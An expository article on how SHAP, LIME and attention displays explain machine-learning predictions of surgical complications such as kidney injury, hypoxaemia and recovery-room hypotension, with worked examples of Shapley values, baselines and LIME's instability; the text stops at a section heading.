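# SHAP, LIME and attention displays as aids to clinician trust in perioperative prediction models

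## Perioperative prediction models and why they are explained

A perioperative prediction model uses data about a surgical patient to estimate the probability of a particular harm before, during or shortly after the operation. Surgeons and anaesthetists have long used simple versions, such as the Revised Cardiac Risk Index, which estimates the risk of heart complications from a few facts about the patient. The need for such models is large. An estimated 4.2 million people died within 30 days of surgery in 2019 (Dong, Ke and colleagues, *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, 2026), and many patients who die after an operation never reach critical care.

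Over the past decade, researchers have turned to machine learning, which fits a model to thousands or millions of past cases and can detect combinations of risk factors that an additive score misses. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to follow how they reach a prediction. Developers therefore often add an explanation to the predicted risk, such as a chart of the factors that raised or lowered it. They commonly justify this by saying that clinicians will not trust a number alone.

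### Three prediction tasks

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, marked by a rise in blood creatinine. In *A Risk Prediction Model (CMC-AKIX) for Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury*, Min, Min and colleagues (2025) built models to predict it from 239,267 operations at seven South Korean hospitals, 7,935 (3.3%) of which led to kidney injury within 30 days. The models use 38 inputs, or features, available before surgery: age, blood pressure, existing illnesses, laboratory results, the expected length of the operation, and whether the patient takes certain blood-pressure drugs or anti-inflammatory painkillers. A team that knows the risk is high can review those drugs, plan tighter control of blood pressure and fluids, and check creatinine more often after surgery. In *Opal*, Bishara, Wong and colleagues (2021) ran a similar model with 155 features just before the patient left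 for the operating theatre, reasoning that an anaesthetist with early warning can still act to lower the risk.

During the operation, the time scale is minutes. A pulse oximeter, the clip on the patient's finger, detects low blood oxygen (hypoxaemia) only once it has begun. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) presented Prescience, a system that estimates the risk of oxygen saturation falling to 92% or lower within the next five minutes. They developed it on 53,126 procedures from two hospitals. At each time point it combines 3,905 features, drawn from fixed facts about the patient and the running record from the monitors, the ventilator and the drug chart. Five minutes is enough to check the airway, change the ventilator settings or give more oxygen, and Lundberg and colleagues attribute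 about a fifth of the predicted risk to drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control.

The third task is predicting low blood pressure in the recovery room, where staff measure blood pressure less often than in theatre and can miss a fall. In *Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension*, Palla, Hyland and colleagues (2021) used 104,875 procedures from two University of Washington hospitals. Their model runs once, as the patient leaves theatre, on preoperative facts and summaries of vital signs and drugs from three phases of the anaesthetic. It predicts whether mean arterial pressure will drop below 65 mmHg at least once in the first six hours of recovery, which happened to 12% of patients. A high predicted risk could prompt staff to measure blood pressure more often, continue an infusion that supports it, or look for a cause such as fluid loss. Patients whose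 clinicians foresaw and prevented hypotension count as not having had it, so the model predicts the hypotension that ordinary care fails to prevent rather than a patient's underlying tendency to low pressure.

In *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine*, Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues (2024) divide models of complications into those that estimate a patient's risk and those that warn in real time. The first group mostly uses tables with one row per patient, while the second mostly uses time series. Explaining a prediction from a time series involves asking which moment mattered as well as which measurement.

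### How the models compute a risk

All three tasks have models built from gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a short series of questions (is the patient over 65? was the lowest blood pressure under 60?) that ends in a score. One small tree predicts poorly, so gradient boosting fits a second tree to the first one's errors and keeps adding trees in this way, often for hundreds of rounds. The predicted risk is the sum of all the scores, converted into a probability. Anyone can follow a single tree, but nobody can read several hundred and see how they combine into a prediction.

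A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a non-linear function to the total. Training adjusts the weights until the final output fits the recorded outcomes. The network that Min and colleagues built to predict kidney injury is small, with 50 inputs after encoding, three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 32 units, and one output. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, it still has about 6,400 adjustable numbers, none of which has a clinical meaning by itself. Other networks take sequences as input. *Machine learning-based prediction of intraoperative hypoxemia for pediatric patients* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared boosted trees with two such networks on readings taken every two seconds. One was a long short-term memory network, which carries a running summary forward through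 time. The other was a transformer, which combines information from different moments according to attention weights.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Developers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Palla and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.82 for recovery-room hypotension.

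The advantage of complex models over logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, varies considerably on this measure. For kidney injury, Min and colleagues obtained 0.836 with boosted trees, 0.832 with the neural network and 0.825 with logistic regression. Bishara and colleagues found a wide gap, 0.85 for boosted trees against 0.73 for logistic regression, but they gave the regression only the features that had mattered most in the boosted trees, so the comparison may overstate the trees' advantage.

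Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have the complication. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave the order of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but the probabilities would be far too low. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) trained models on two of three Japanese hospitals and tested them on the third, in rotation. The models that included data from during and just after surgery reached AUROCs of 0.810 to 0.817, but their predictions were too extreme and, overall, too high, by amounts that differed between hospitals. A clinician who acts on everyone above a fixed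 risk needs accurate probabilities, yet only 39 of the 190 studies that Dong and colleagues reviewed reported calibration. An explanation does not correct poor calibration, since it accounts for whatever risk the model produced, accurate or not.

### Readable models and post hoc explanations

Some models need no separate explanation. Logistic regression gives each feature one multiplier on the odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), and these multipliers make up the model. In Min and colleagues' regression on clinical risk factors, chronic kidney disease multiplies the odds of kidney injury by 2.25 and each year of age by 1.02, so ten extra years multiply them by about 1.23. Anti-inflammatory painkillers have a multiplier of 1.00, so they add nothing once the other factors are included. A reader can dispute any of these numbers and still see exactly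 how the model uses them.

Boosted trees and neural networks offer nothing comparable, so developers use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and a baseline among the features. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for inputs close to a single patient's. Attention displays are a borderline case because the weights come from inside the network, but developers present them to clinicians for the same purpose.

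Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, a patient's odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are 2.4 times the typical level. The Prescience display breaks this into factors that multiply together: 1.9 for a high body mass index, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the amount of air per breath), 0.75 for a normal pulse, which lowers the risk, and 1.2 for everything else. A global explanation summarises the model over many patients. Palla and colleagues ranked their features by average SHAP value, ignoring sign, across the 17,029 procedures in their test set. Such a ranking is useful for checking whether a model relies on sensible inputs. It doesn't explain why a particular patient's risk is high, because a feature near the top may contribute nothing in her case, and an average without signs doesn't show whether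 a feature raises or lowers risk. Palla and colleagues therefore showed the clinicians who tried out their model the five features that contributed most to each case.

### Trust, reliance and a case where trust does harm

Trust here means a clinician's stated or felt willingness to depend on a model, and reliance means the observed use of its output in a judgement or decision. An anaesthetist may trust a model without relying on it, for example by praising it in a questionnaire but never changing a plan because of it. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

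More trust is not always better for the patient. Palla and colleagues describe an average day on which 44 patients go to the recovery room and six become hypotensive. At one possible alarm threshold, the model flags 11 patients, four of whom become hypotensive. The other two are among the 33 patients it does not flag.

Suppose one of those two has lost more blood than expected, and her anaesthetist plans to ask for a blood pressure reading every five minutes. The model predicts a low risk. An anaesthetist with little faith in the model sticks to the plan, and the nurse catches the fall in blood pressure early. An anaesthetist who trusts the model drops the extra readings, and the fall goes unnoticed until the next routine check, perhaps 15 minutes later. More trust led to more reliance, which left the patient worse off. Dropping the readings would have been harmless for the 31 patients without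 a flag who stayed well, so daily experience would give the anaesthetist little reason to doubt the habit.

### The argument for explanations

Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, describe models that consistently outperform conventional clinical scores and yet remain largely unused at the bedside, and they examine explanation as the bridge between the two. Lundberg and colleagues had blamed the same problem on predictions that are hard to interpret and therefore hard to act on. In a University of Washington announcement their senior author, Su-In Lee, said that the new method "opens this black box". For Dong and colleagues, explanations let clinicians understand how a model arrives at a prediction, detect bias and judge reliability, all of which they consider critical for trust. Put together and spelled out, the case runs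 as follows:

1. Clinicians ignore models they do not trust.
2. The opacity of the models causes the distrust.
3. An explanation shows the model's reasoning.
4. Seeing that reasoning lets clinicians tell good predictions from bad ones.
5. Their decisions therefore improve.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Asking anaesthetists whether they trust a model, with and without an explanation, can test whether opacity makes them distrust it. It can't show that they tell good predictions from bad, which requires a study that includes wrong predictions and records what clinicians do with them. Surveys of clinicians also can't establish whether an explanation shows the model's reasoning, because that depends on the explanation method.

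Lundberg and colleagues also argue, independently of trust, that an explanation may point to something the anaesthetist can change. During an operation, the anaesthetist can raise a low tidal volume by adjusting the ventilator but cannot change the patient's body mass index. A display that separates these two kinds of factor could suggest what to do next.

### How common explanations are

Dong and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2013 and June 2023 that applied machine learning to health records to predict outcomes after surgery. Of the 190 studies they included, 56 (29.5%) reported any kind of explanation. SHAP was the most common method, used in 26 studies. Another 16 scored how much each feature helped decision trees separate patients, 10 used regression coefficients, and three altered or removed features to see how much performance dropped. Only three studies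 applied an explanation to deep learning, although 77 of the 190 used some kind of neural network.

The 29.5% counts coefficient tables and whole-model rankings along with explanations of single predictions, so the share of studies that could have shown a clinician why a particular patient was at risk is probably lower. The figure is also dated, and it excludes models that predict only events during the operation, such as Prescience. SHAP has since been used even in very small projects. *Explainable machine learning for preoperative prediction of acute kidney injury* (Lin, Lin and Gao, 2026) applied it to a model developed on 616 patients with hip fractures, 54 of whom had the outcome. Wang and colleagues, whose search ran to March 2026, call SHAP the dominant method in anaesthesiology, but found that most models of postoperative delirium still come with no explanation.

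## SHAP: dividing a predicted risk among the patient's features

SHAP is based on a method from game theory for dividing a joint profit among people who work together, when each smaller team among them would have earned a different amount. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed adding the people one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in profit, and averaging each person's credit over every possible order of joining. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with an early use of this idea for predictions, in which the features replace the people and the gap between the prediction and a baseline replaces the profit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the method SHAP and showed that LIME and five other explanation methods already had the same additive form.

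### A patient with two risk factors

Suppose a model predicts the risk of kidney injury after surgery from whether the patient has chronic kidney disease and whether her blood pressure fell too low during the operation. It predicts a risk of 5% for a patient with neither, 9% with low blood pressure alone, 11% with kidney disease alone and 25% with both. Our patient has both, so there are 20 percentage points of added risk to divide between the two features.

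| Order in which the features enter | Hypotension adds | Kidney disease adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotension, then kidney disease | 4 points (5% to 9%) | 16 points (9% to 25%) |
| Kidney disease, then hypotension | 14 points (11% to 25%) | 6 points (5% to 11%) |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 9 points | 11 points |

The two values add up to 20, as they should. Hypotension alone adds 4 points and kidney disease alone adds 6. The other 10 appear only when the two occur together, an effect statisticians call an interaction. SHAP splits those 10 points equally between the two features, so hypotension gets 4 + 5 = 9 and kidney disease gets 6 + 5 = 11.

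Nobody can recover this from the display. Imagine another model in which hypotension always adds 9 points and kidney disease always adds 11, so that its four predictions are 5%, 14%, 16% and 25%. It has no interaction at all, and its chart for this patient looks identical. Yet the models differ on something an anaesthetist would want to know. For the same patient without hypotension, the interacting model predicts 11%, a drop of 14 points, while the additive model predicts 16%, a drop of 9. Reading the 9-point bar as the reduction in predicted risk would be right for one model and wrong for the other. (Whether raising the blood pressure would protect the kidneys is a causal question, which a SHAP value does not answer for either model.)

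*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) proposed SHAP interaction values to deal with this. The values form a grid of separate effects and pair effects, which here would contain 4, 6 and a shared 10. In a model of long-term mortality, the paper found that a systolic blood pressure of 180 mmHg raised the predicted risk more at younger ages. But a model with 38 features, such as the South Korean one for kidney injury, has 703 pairs, far too many to show at the bedside.

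### The formula and the properties behind it

For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of the model's features, and *d* is the number of features. *S* is a set of features that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is its size. The large sigma means we add up the results for every such set, including the empty one. The function *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known, minus the baseline, so *v* of the empty set is zero. The square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to *S*.

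The fraction is a weight, equal to the probability that a random ordering of the features places the members of *S* before *i* and all the others after it. An exclamation mark denotes a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). There are *d*! ways to order *d* features, and |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! of them meet this condition. With two features, both weights are 1/2, so the kidney example needed only a simple average. With three, the weight is 1/3 when *i* is added to no other features, 1/6 when it is added to either of the others alone, and 1/3 when it is added to both.

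Other ways of sharing out the credit are possible. Shapley's argument for this one was that it alone meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the values sum to the prediction minus the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set get equal values.
- **Null player:** a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's value is the sum of its values in the two.

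The kidney example shows why these conditions allow only one division. The model can be split into three parts: one adds 4 points for hypotension, one adds 6 for kidney disease, and one adds 10 only when both are present. Under the null-player condition, hypotension gets the 4 points and kidney disease gets the 6. In the third part, neither feature adds anything without the other, so symmetry and efficiency require 5 points each. Additivity then gives totals of 9 for hypotension and 11 for kidney disease. Sarpong and Commey sketch the general proof, which breaks any set of predictions into parts of this kind. The equal split of the interaction is therefore a convention about fairness, not a finding about kidneys or even about which of the two features the model actually used.

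Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from slightly different requirements. They kept efficiency under the name local accuracy, required a missing feature to get zero, and added consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every combination as before, its value must not fall. An older shortcut for decision trees does not guarantee consistency because it credits features only in the order in which the tree splits on them. Lundberg and colleagues show in their tree paper that a model can come to depend more on a feature while the shortcut gives that feature less credit. They also compared the methods with how people thought the credit should be divided in 12 simple scenarios. The Shapley-based methods agreed with the human consensus every time and the shortcut did not, though agreement on toy problems is weak evidence of how a surgeon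 would read a chart with 15 bars.

All these guarantees concern the division of *v*. They do not say what *v* should be.

### What it means to leave a feature out

A model trained on 38 inputs needs 38 values, so computing *v*(*S*) requires a rule for what the model predicts when only some of them are known. Training a separate model on every subset of the features would take far too much computation. In practice, software fills the gaps with values from other patients, runs the model many times and averages the predictions. Researchers disagree about which patients should supply the values.

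Independent replacement draws the missing values from any background patient, regardless of the known values, while conditional averaging draws them only from patients who share those known values. The technical literature usually calls the first approach interventional or marginal and the second observational or conditional. The two agree when features are statistically independent, but clinical features seldom are.

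Suppose a hospital records diabetes twice, as feature A on the problem list and feature B on the preoperative form, and the two entries always match. The model uses A and ignores B. Its average prediction is 15%, and it predicts 25% for our patient, who has diabetes, so A adds 10 percentage points.

Suppose we use independent replacement and know only B. The software fills in A from random patients, most of whom do not have diabetes, and the average prediction stays at 15%. B adds nothing whether it enters before or after A, so A gets 10 points and B gets 0.

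With conditional averaging, the average for B includes only patients who have B. All of them also have A, so the average prediction rises to 25%. B therefore gets all 10 points when it is added first, and A gets all 10 when A is added first. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 5 points, even though the model does not use B.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a copied feature of this kind to argue against conditional averaging. They point out that we can set a model's inputs to any values. How those inputs are related in the real world doesn't affect what the model does with them, so a feature it ignores should get zero. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a hiring model that accepts every man and rejects every woman, regardless of lifting ability. A man who lifts well scores 0.10 above average.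 Conditional averaging attributes 0.05 of this to his being male and 0.05 to his lifting, while independent replacement attributes all 0.10 to his being male. The conditional values would therefore mislead anyone checking the model for discrimination.

Independent replacement, however, can create impossible patients. If a model uses both systolic and mean arterial pressure, replacing only one of them can produce a patient whose mean pressure is higher than her systolic pressure. The model never trained on such a patient, so its output for her is extrapolation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats the difficulties with both methods as serious: conditional averaging requires a further model of how the features are related, and independent replacement takes the original model outside the data it learned from.

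I find the most useful way through in the distinction that gives its title to a paper by Hugh Chen's group.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent replacement and conditional averaging depends on the question being asked. In one experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and reset up to ten of the top-ranked features to their averages. Resetting features in the order given by independent replacement lowered the predicted risk of default far more, because that ranking included only features the model used. In another experiment, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40, because it gave some credit to related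 genes that the fitted model had happened to drop.

Independent replacement is the better choice when a clinician asks why the model gave this patient 25%, because the question is about the model. Conditional averaging can give credit to a measurement that the model never received. Chen and colleagues showed this with a model of five-year mortality that used age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it got credit because it is correlated with the inputs. This can help an auditor who suspects that a model is reconstructing a feature its developers deliberately left out.

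The history adds some confusion because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional averaging but, since that is hard to compute, approximated it by assuming independent features. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. For tables of patient data, Sarpong and Commey now recommend independent replacement as the default, with a discussion of the conditional version where features are linked by their construction. The confusion persists in clinical writing. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, list as a limitation that SHAP assumes features contribute independently to predictions. This is imprecise, because the Shapley formula accounts for interactions by dividing them up, and the independence assumption concerns only how the software fills in missing values.

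### Computing the values

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, from four with two features to about 275 billion with 38. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features, so for most models the software has to estimate the SHAP values.

One way to estimate Shapley values is to sample random orders of the features. For each order, the software picks a random background patient and starts from that patient's values. It then switches the features one by one to the values of the patient whose risk it is explaining, running the model after each switch and recording how much the prediction changed. After many repetitions, the average change for each feature approaches its Shapley value under independent replacement. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same patient can give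 slightly different charts, and features with similar Shapley values may swap places. Merrick and Taly show how to calculate confidence intervals for the estimates.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, computes SHAP values with a weighted regression. Each row is a combination of features switched on or off, the outcome is the model's average prediction for that combination, and the fitted coefficients are the SHAP values. A combination with *k* of *d* features switched on gets the weight (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)], where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of combinations of that size. With four features, combinations of one or three get 1/4 and combinations of two get 1/8. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the SHAP values to sum exactly to the prediction minus the baseline. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if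 it includes every combination. If it uses only a sample of them, it usually needs fewer runs of the model than sampling feature orders does.

Both techniques work on any model, including a neural network. *Explainable AI for Trees* gives a faster, exact method for decision trees. For a given set of known features, the method traces the patient's path through a tree. Where the tree splits on a known feature, the method follows her branch. Where it splits on an unknown one, the method follows both branches and weights them by the share of training patients who went each way. The prediction for that set is the weighted average of the scores at the ends of these branches.

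Repeating this for every set would take far too long, but most of the work is the same each time. The algorithm therefore sends all the sets down the tree together. At each branch, it records what proportion of the sets of each size would arrive there, because the Shapley weights depend on set size. At each end point, it works out what every feature on the path contributed, and because of additivity it can sum the results over all the trees. The number of steps grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of end points per tree and the square of the depth. One of the models in the paper predicts kidney failure from 333 features, using 2,300 trees of depth five at most. That gives a bound of roughly 1.8 million steps per patient, whereas the number of subsets of 333 features has 101 digits.

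Lundberg and colleagues estimated that comparably precise sampling for their kidney data would have taken nearly two days of processor time, and more than three years for the interaction values. This speed advantage is a large part of why SHAP and boosted trees are so often used together. The values are exact in the sense that they contain no sampling error, but they still depend on how the software handles unknown features. Following both branches when a feature is unknown only partly reflects how features are correlated, so it matches neither independent replacement nor full conditional averaging. The software also offers a version that treats features as independent by comparing the patient with background patients one at a time.

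### Log-odds, odds and percentage points

In the kidney example, SHAP divided a probability. For boosted trees, SHAP software commonly divides the sum of the trees' scores instead. This sum is the logarithm of the outcome's odds (the log-odds), which the model then converts to a probability.

The factors in the hypoxaemia display multiply because adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. If hypotension contributes *a* to the log-odds and kidney disease contributes *b*, the odds are multiplied by e^*a* × e^*b*, where e is about 2.718. A contribution of 0.69 doubles the odds, and one of −0.69 halves them.

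A SHAP bar of 0.69 represents a doubling of the odds, and the resulting change in percentage points depends on the patient's starting risk. Doubling the odds raises a risk of 1% to about 2%, a risk of 5% to 9.5%, and a risk of 50% to 67%. These are rises of about 1, 4.5 and 17 percentage points, so it would be wrong to read the bar as 69 percentage points or as 0.69 of a point.

In log-odds, the four predictions in the kidney example become −2.94, −2.31, −2.09 and −1.10. Averaging over the two orders gives contributions of 0.81 for hypotension and 1.03 for kidney disease, which multiply the odds by about 2.25 and 2.81. Together they raise the odds about 6.3-fold, from 1:19 to 1:3, which is the same rise in risk from 5% to 25%.

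The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If the two effects added in log-odds, the model would predict about 19% for a patient with both risk factors, compared with 15% if they added in percentage points. So about 4 of the 10 percentage points of interaction come from the conversion to probability, and only the other 6 or so reflect a combination that is worse than the separate odds would suggest.

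Lundberg and colleagues say that no simple adjustment converts a model's Shapley values into those of a nonlinear transformation of its output. Software that shows percentage points therefore has to explain the probability directly, by sampling or by an approximation for trees.

### Reading a waterfall plot and a beeswarm plot

A waterfall plot explains one patient's prediction. It starts at the baseline, adds a bar for each feature, and ends at the prediction. A bar points right if the feature raises the prediction and left if it lowers it. In a simple example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10%, age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4, and current medication subtracts 1, so the patient's risk is 15%.

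It helps to check the units first, because a hurried reader could easily mistake an absolute change in risk for a relative one. The same primer shows a waterfall plot, on the probability scale, for a patient in a heart-disease data set. Chest pain type contributes −0.15, one electrocardiogram feature contributes +0.14, and the values for all the features sum to −0.19. The primer describes this as a predicted risk about 36% lower than average. Both numbers are correct, because a fall of 19 percentage points from an average of about 53% is a relative fall of 36%.

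The intermediate totals in a waterfall plot are also easy to misread. In the kidney example, the plot could rise from 5% to 16% with kidney disease and then to 25% with hypotension, but the model predicts 11%, not 16%, for a patient with kidney disease alone. Each bar averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can be added, so only the first and last values on the plot are predictions for a patient.

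A beeswarm plot shows SHAP values for many patients, with a row for each feature and a dot in that row for each patient. The dot's horizontal position is the patient's SHAP value for that feature, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was low or high. Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values. If the high-creatinine dots lie to the right, the model associates high creatinine with higher risk. Readers who move between waterfall and beeswarm plots can misread the colours. Red commonly marks a contribution that raises the risk on a waterfall plot, but on a beeswarm plot it often marks a high value of the feature, which may lower the risk.

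The spread of dots in a row shows variation between patients that an average hides. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found long tails to the right for many medical tests. Most people had unremarkable results that hardly affected their predictions, while a few had extreme results that affected them greatly. A bar chart of the average size of each feature's effect would place such a test near the bottom, though it might be the main reason for one patient's high risk. Dots of the same colour that lie far apart suggest interactions, since the same measurement affects different patients' predictions by different amounts.

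### The choice of baseline patients

Every SHAP value is relative to a reference patient. In the kidney example, that patient had neither risk factor. If the reference patient instead has chronic kidney disease but no hypotension, the baseline becomes 11%. Kidney disease then gets 0, because both patients have it, and hypotension gets all 14 remaining percentage points. The model and the patient are the same, but the values now explain why she is at higher risk than others with her condition, rather than why she is at higher risk than a healthy patient. This second comparison may be more helpful to an anaesthetist who already knows about the kidney disease.

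Software normally compares the patient with a whole group and averages the results. For a linear model under independent replacement, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the group's average. In the South Korean logistic regression for kidney injury, each year of age multiplies the odds by 1.02. A 70-year-old woman's age therefore multiplies her odds by about 1.35 if she is compared with surgical patients whose average age is 55, but by about 0.91 if she is compared with hip-fracture patients whose average age is 75. Two correct charts can therefore show her age raising her risk in one case and lowering it in the other.

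*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) criticises the usual choice of background group as arbitrary and argues that nobody can interpret the values properly without access to that group. Sarpong and Commey cover this point in a proposed ten-item checklist for published studies, which includes the exact output that the method divides (probability or log-odds, for instance), the baseline, how absent features are treated and the number of samples. Depending on these choices, the bar for hypotension in our example could show 9 points, 14 points or 0.81.

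Missing data cause a related problem that is rarely visible on a chart. Of the 190 surgical studies that Dong and colleagues reviewed, 93 filled in missing values, and 45 of those used a simple summary such as the average or the most common value. In a linear model, a missing laboratory result that is filled in with the background average has a SHAP value of exactly zero. The chart then looks the same as it would for a patient whose result was average, so a clinician may be reassured by a value that was never measured.

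## LIME: fitting a simple model around one patient

SHAP compares a patient with a background group, while LIME uses data close to the patient's own. It makes changes to her data, records how the complex model's predictions respond, and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method a year before SHAP. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can use this list to judge whether to believe the prediction.

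### From artificial patients to a bar chart

Suppose a model predicts kidney injury from 38 features. LIME software creates several thousand artificial patients by randomly changing the real patient's features. One might have a mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg instead of 70, and another might be ten years older with a lower haemoglobin. The software then runs the complex model on each one. It doesn't need outcomes for these patients, because the simple surrogate model is fitted to the complex model's predictions, whether or not they are correct.

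LIME gives more weight to artificial patients who resemble the real one. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance from the real patient and *σ* is a width that the developer chooses. If only blood pressure differs and the width is 10 mmHg, an artificial patient 5 mmHg away gets a weight of 0.78, one 10 mmHg away gets 0.37, and one 20 mmHg away gets 0.02. With several features, the developer must also decide what difference in age counts as the same distance as 10 mmHg.

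Finally, the software fits a weighted linear regression that uses only a few of the features, and displays the coefficients as bars. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one objective, which in slightly simpler notation is:

$$E(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\bigl[L_x(f,g)+\Omega(g)\bigr]$$

Here *x* is the patient, *f* is the complex model, and *g* is a candidate surrogate from a family *G*, such as all linear models. The explanation *E*(*x*) is the surrogate with the smallest total of two terms. The term Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, and the other term is the local error:

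$$L_x(f,g)=\sum_{z\in Z}w_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z')\bigr]^2$$

The set *Z* contains the artificial patients. Each has two versions, *z*, with all the features the complex model needs, and *z*′, simplified for the surrogate, in which a laboratory result might be just "high" or "not high". The factor *w*ₓ(*z*) is the closeness weight. If the surrogate's prediction differs from the complex model's by 5 percentage points for an artificial patient with weight 0.37, that patient adds 0.37 × 5², or about 9, to the error.

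In the paper, the penalty is zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* features and infinite if it uses more, which limits the number of bars in the chart. Finding the best five features out of 38 would mean trying about 500,000 combinations. To avoid this, the software selects *K* features with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks most coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the regression with only those features. A feature missing from a five-bar chart may still influence the model's prediction, since it may have ranked sixth.

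### How far the neighbourhood extends

Suppose a model uses only mean arterial pressure and predicts a 25% risk below 65 mmHg and 5% otherwise. Our patient is at 70 mmHg, so her predicted risk is 5%. The table shows the straight line LIME would fit over different pressure ranges if it spread the artificial patients evenly across each range and weighted them equally.

| Range of pressures (mmHg) | Slope (percentage points per mmHg) | Line's prediction at 70 mmHg | Fit score (R²) |
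|---|---|---|---|
| 66 to 74 | 0 | 5% | undefined |
| 60 to 80 | −1.1 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 50 to 90 | −0.7 | 12.5% | 0.70 |
| 40 to 100 | −0.5 | 13.3% | 0.73 |

Between 66 and 74 mmHg, every artificial patient has a predicted risk of 5%, so the fitted line is flat and LIME gives blood pressure no weight. This is correct for small changes, but an anaesthetist would be wrong to conclude that blood pressure doesn't affect the prediction, because a fall of 6 mmHg would raise the predicted risk from 5% to 25%.

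Between 50 and 90 mmHg, three-eighths of the artificial patients are below the threshold, and the line slopes down at about 0.7 percentage points per mmHg. On this line, a fall of 2 mmHg raises the predicted risk by 1.4 points, but in the model it changes nothing. A fall of 6 mmHg raises the risk by about 4 points on the line and by 20 in the model. The line also wrongly shows that any rise above 70 mmHg lowers the risk.

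No choice of range can fix this, because a straight line has a single slope and the rule is a step. The objective also allows other surrogates, including small decision trees, and a tree with a single split at 65 would reproduce the rule exactly. But Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models, and the LIME chart in the clinical primer by Padmanabhan and colleagues uses one too. The example is fairly realistic, because boosted trees, the most common complex models in this field, consist entirely of such steps.

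### Why two runs can differ

LIME draws its artificial patients at random. Suppose it draws only 20, with blood pressures drawn uniformly between 64 and 76 mmHg. Each patient has a one-in-twelve chance of a pressure below 65, so about 18% of runs contain no such patient and give a slope of zero. All the other runs give a negative slope. The chart for the same patient and model could therefore show a bar for blood pressure in one run but not in another.

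Drawing more artificial patients fixes this, and with thousands the slope would settle near −0.8. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant artificial patients get little weight. But with 38 features, an artificial patient gets much weight only if it is close to the real patient on all of them, so even a sample of 5,000 may contain few that do.

Later clinical writers are less confident in LIME than its inventors were. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (2026) warns that repeated runs can rank features differently for the same patient, and that the problem gets worse when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Surgical data are usually imbalanced in this way because most patients do not develop a given complication. Wang and colleagues consider the instability a reason to limit LIME's use in high-stakes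 decisions, where regulators expect reproducible results.

A developer can make the chart repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. But this only hides the variation, because another seed might put a different feature first. Running LIME ten times with different seeds and showing which bars persist would be more informative. It would also separate sampling noise from the effect of neighbourhood size, which remains however many samples LIME draws.

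### Impossible patients and the fit score

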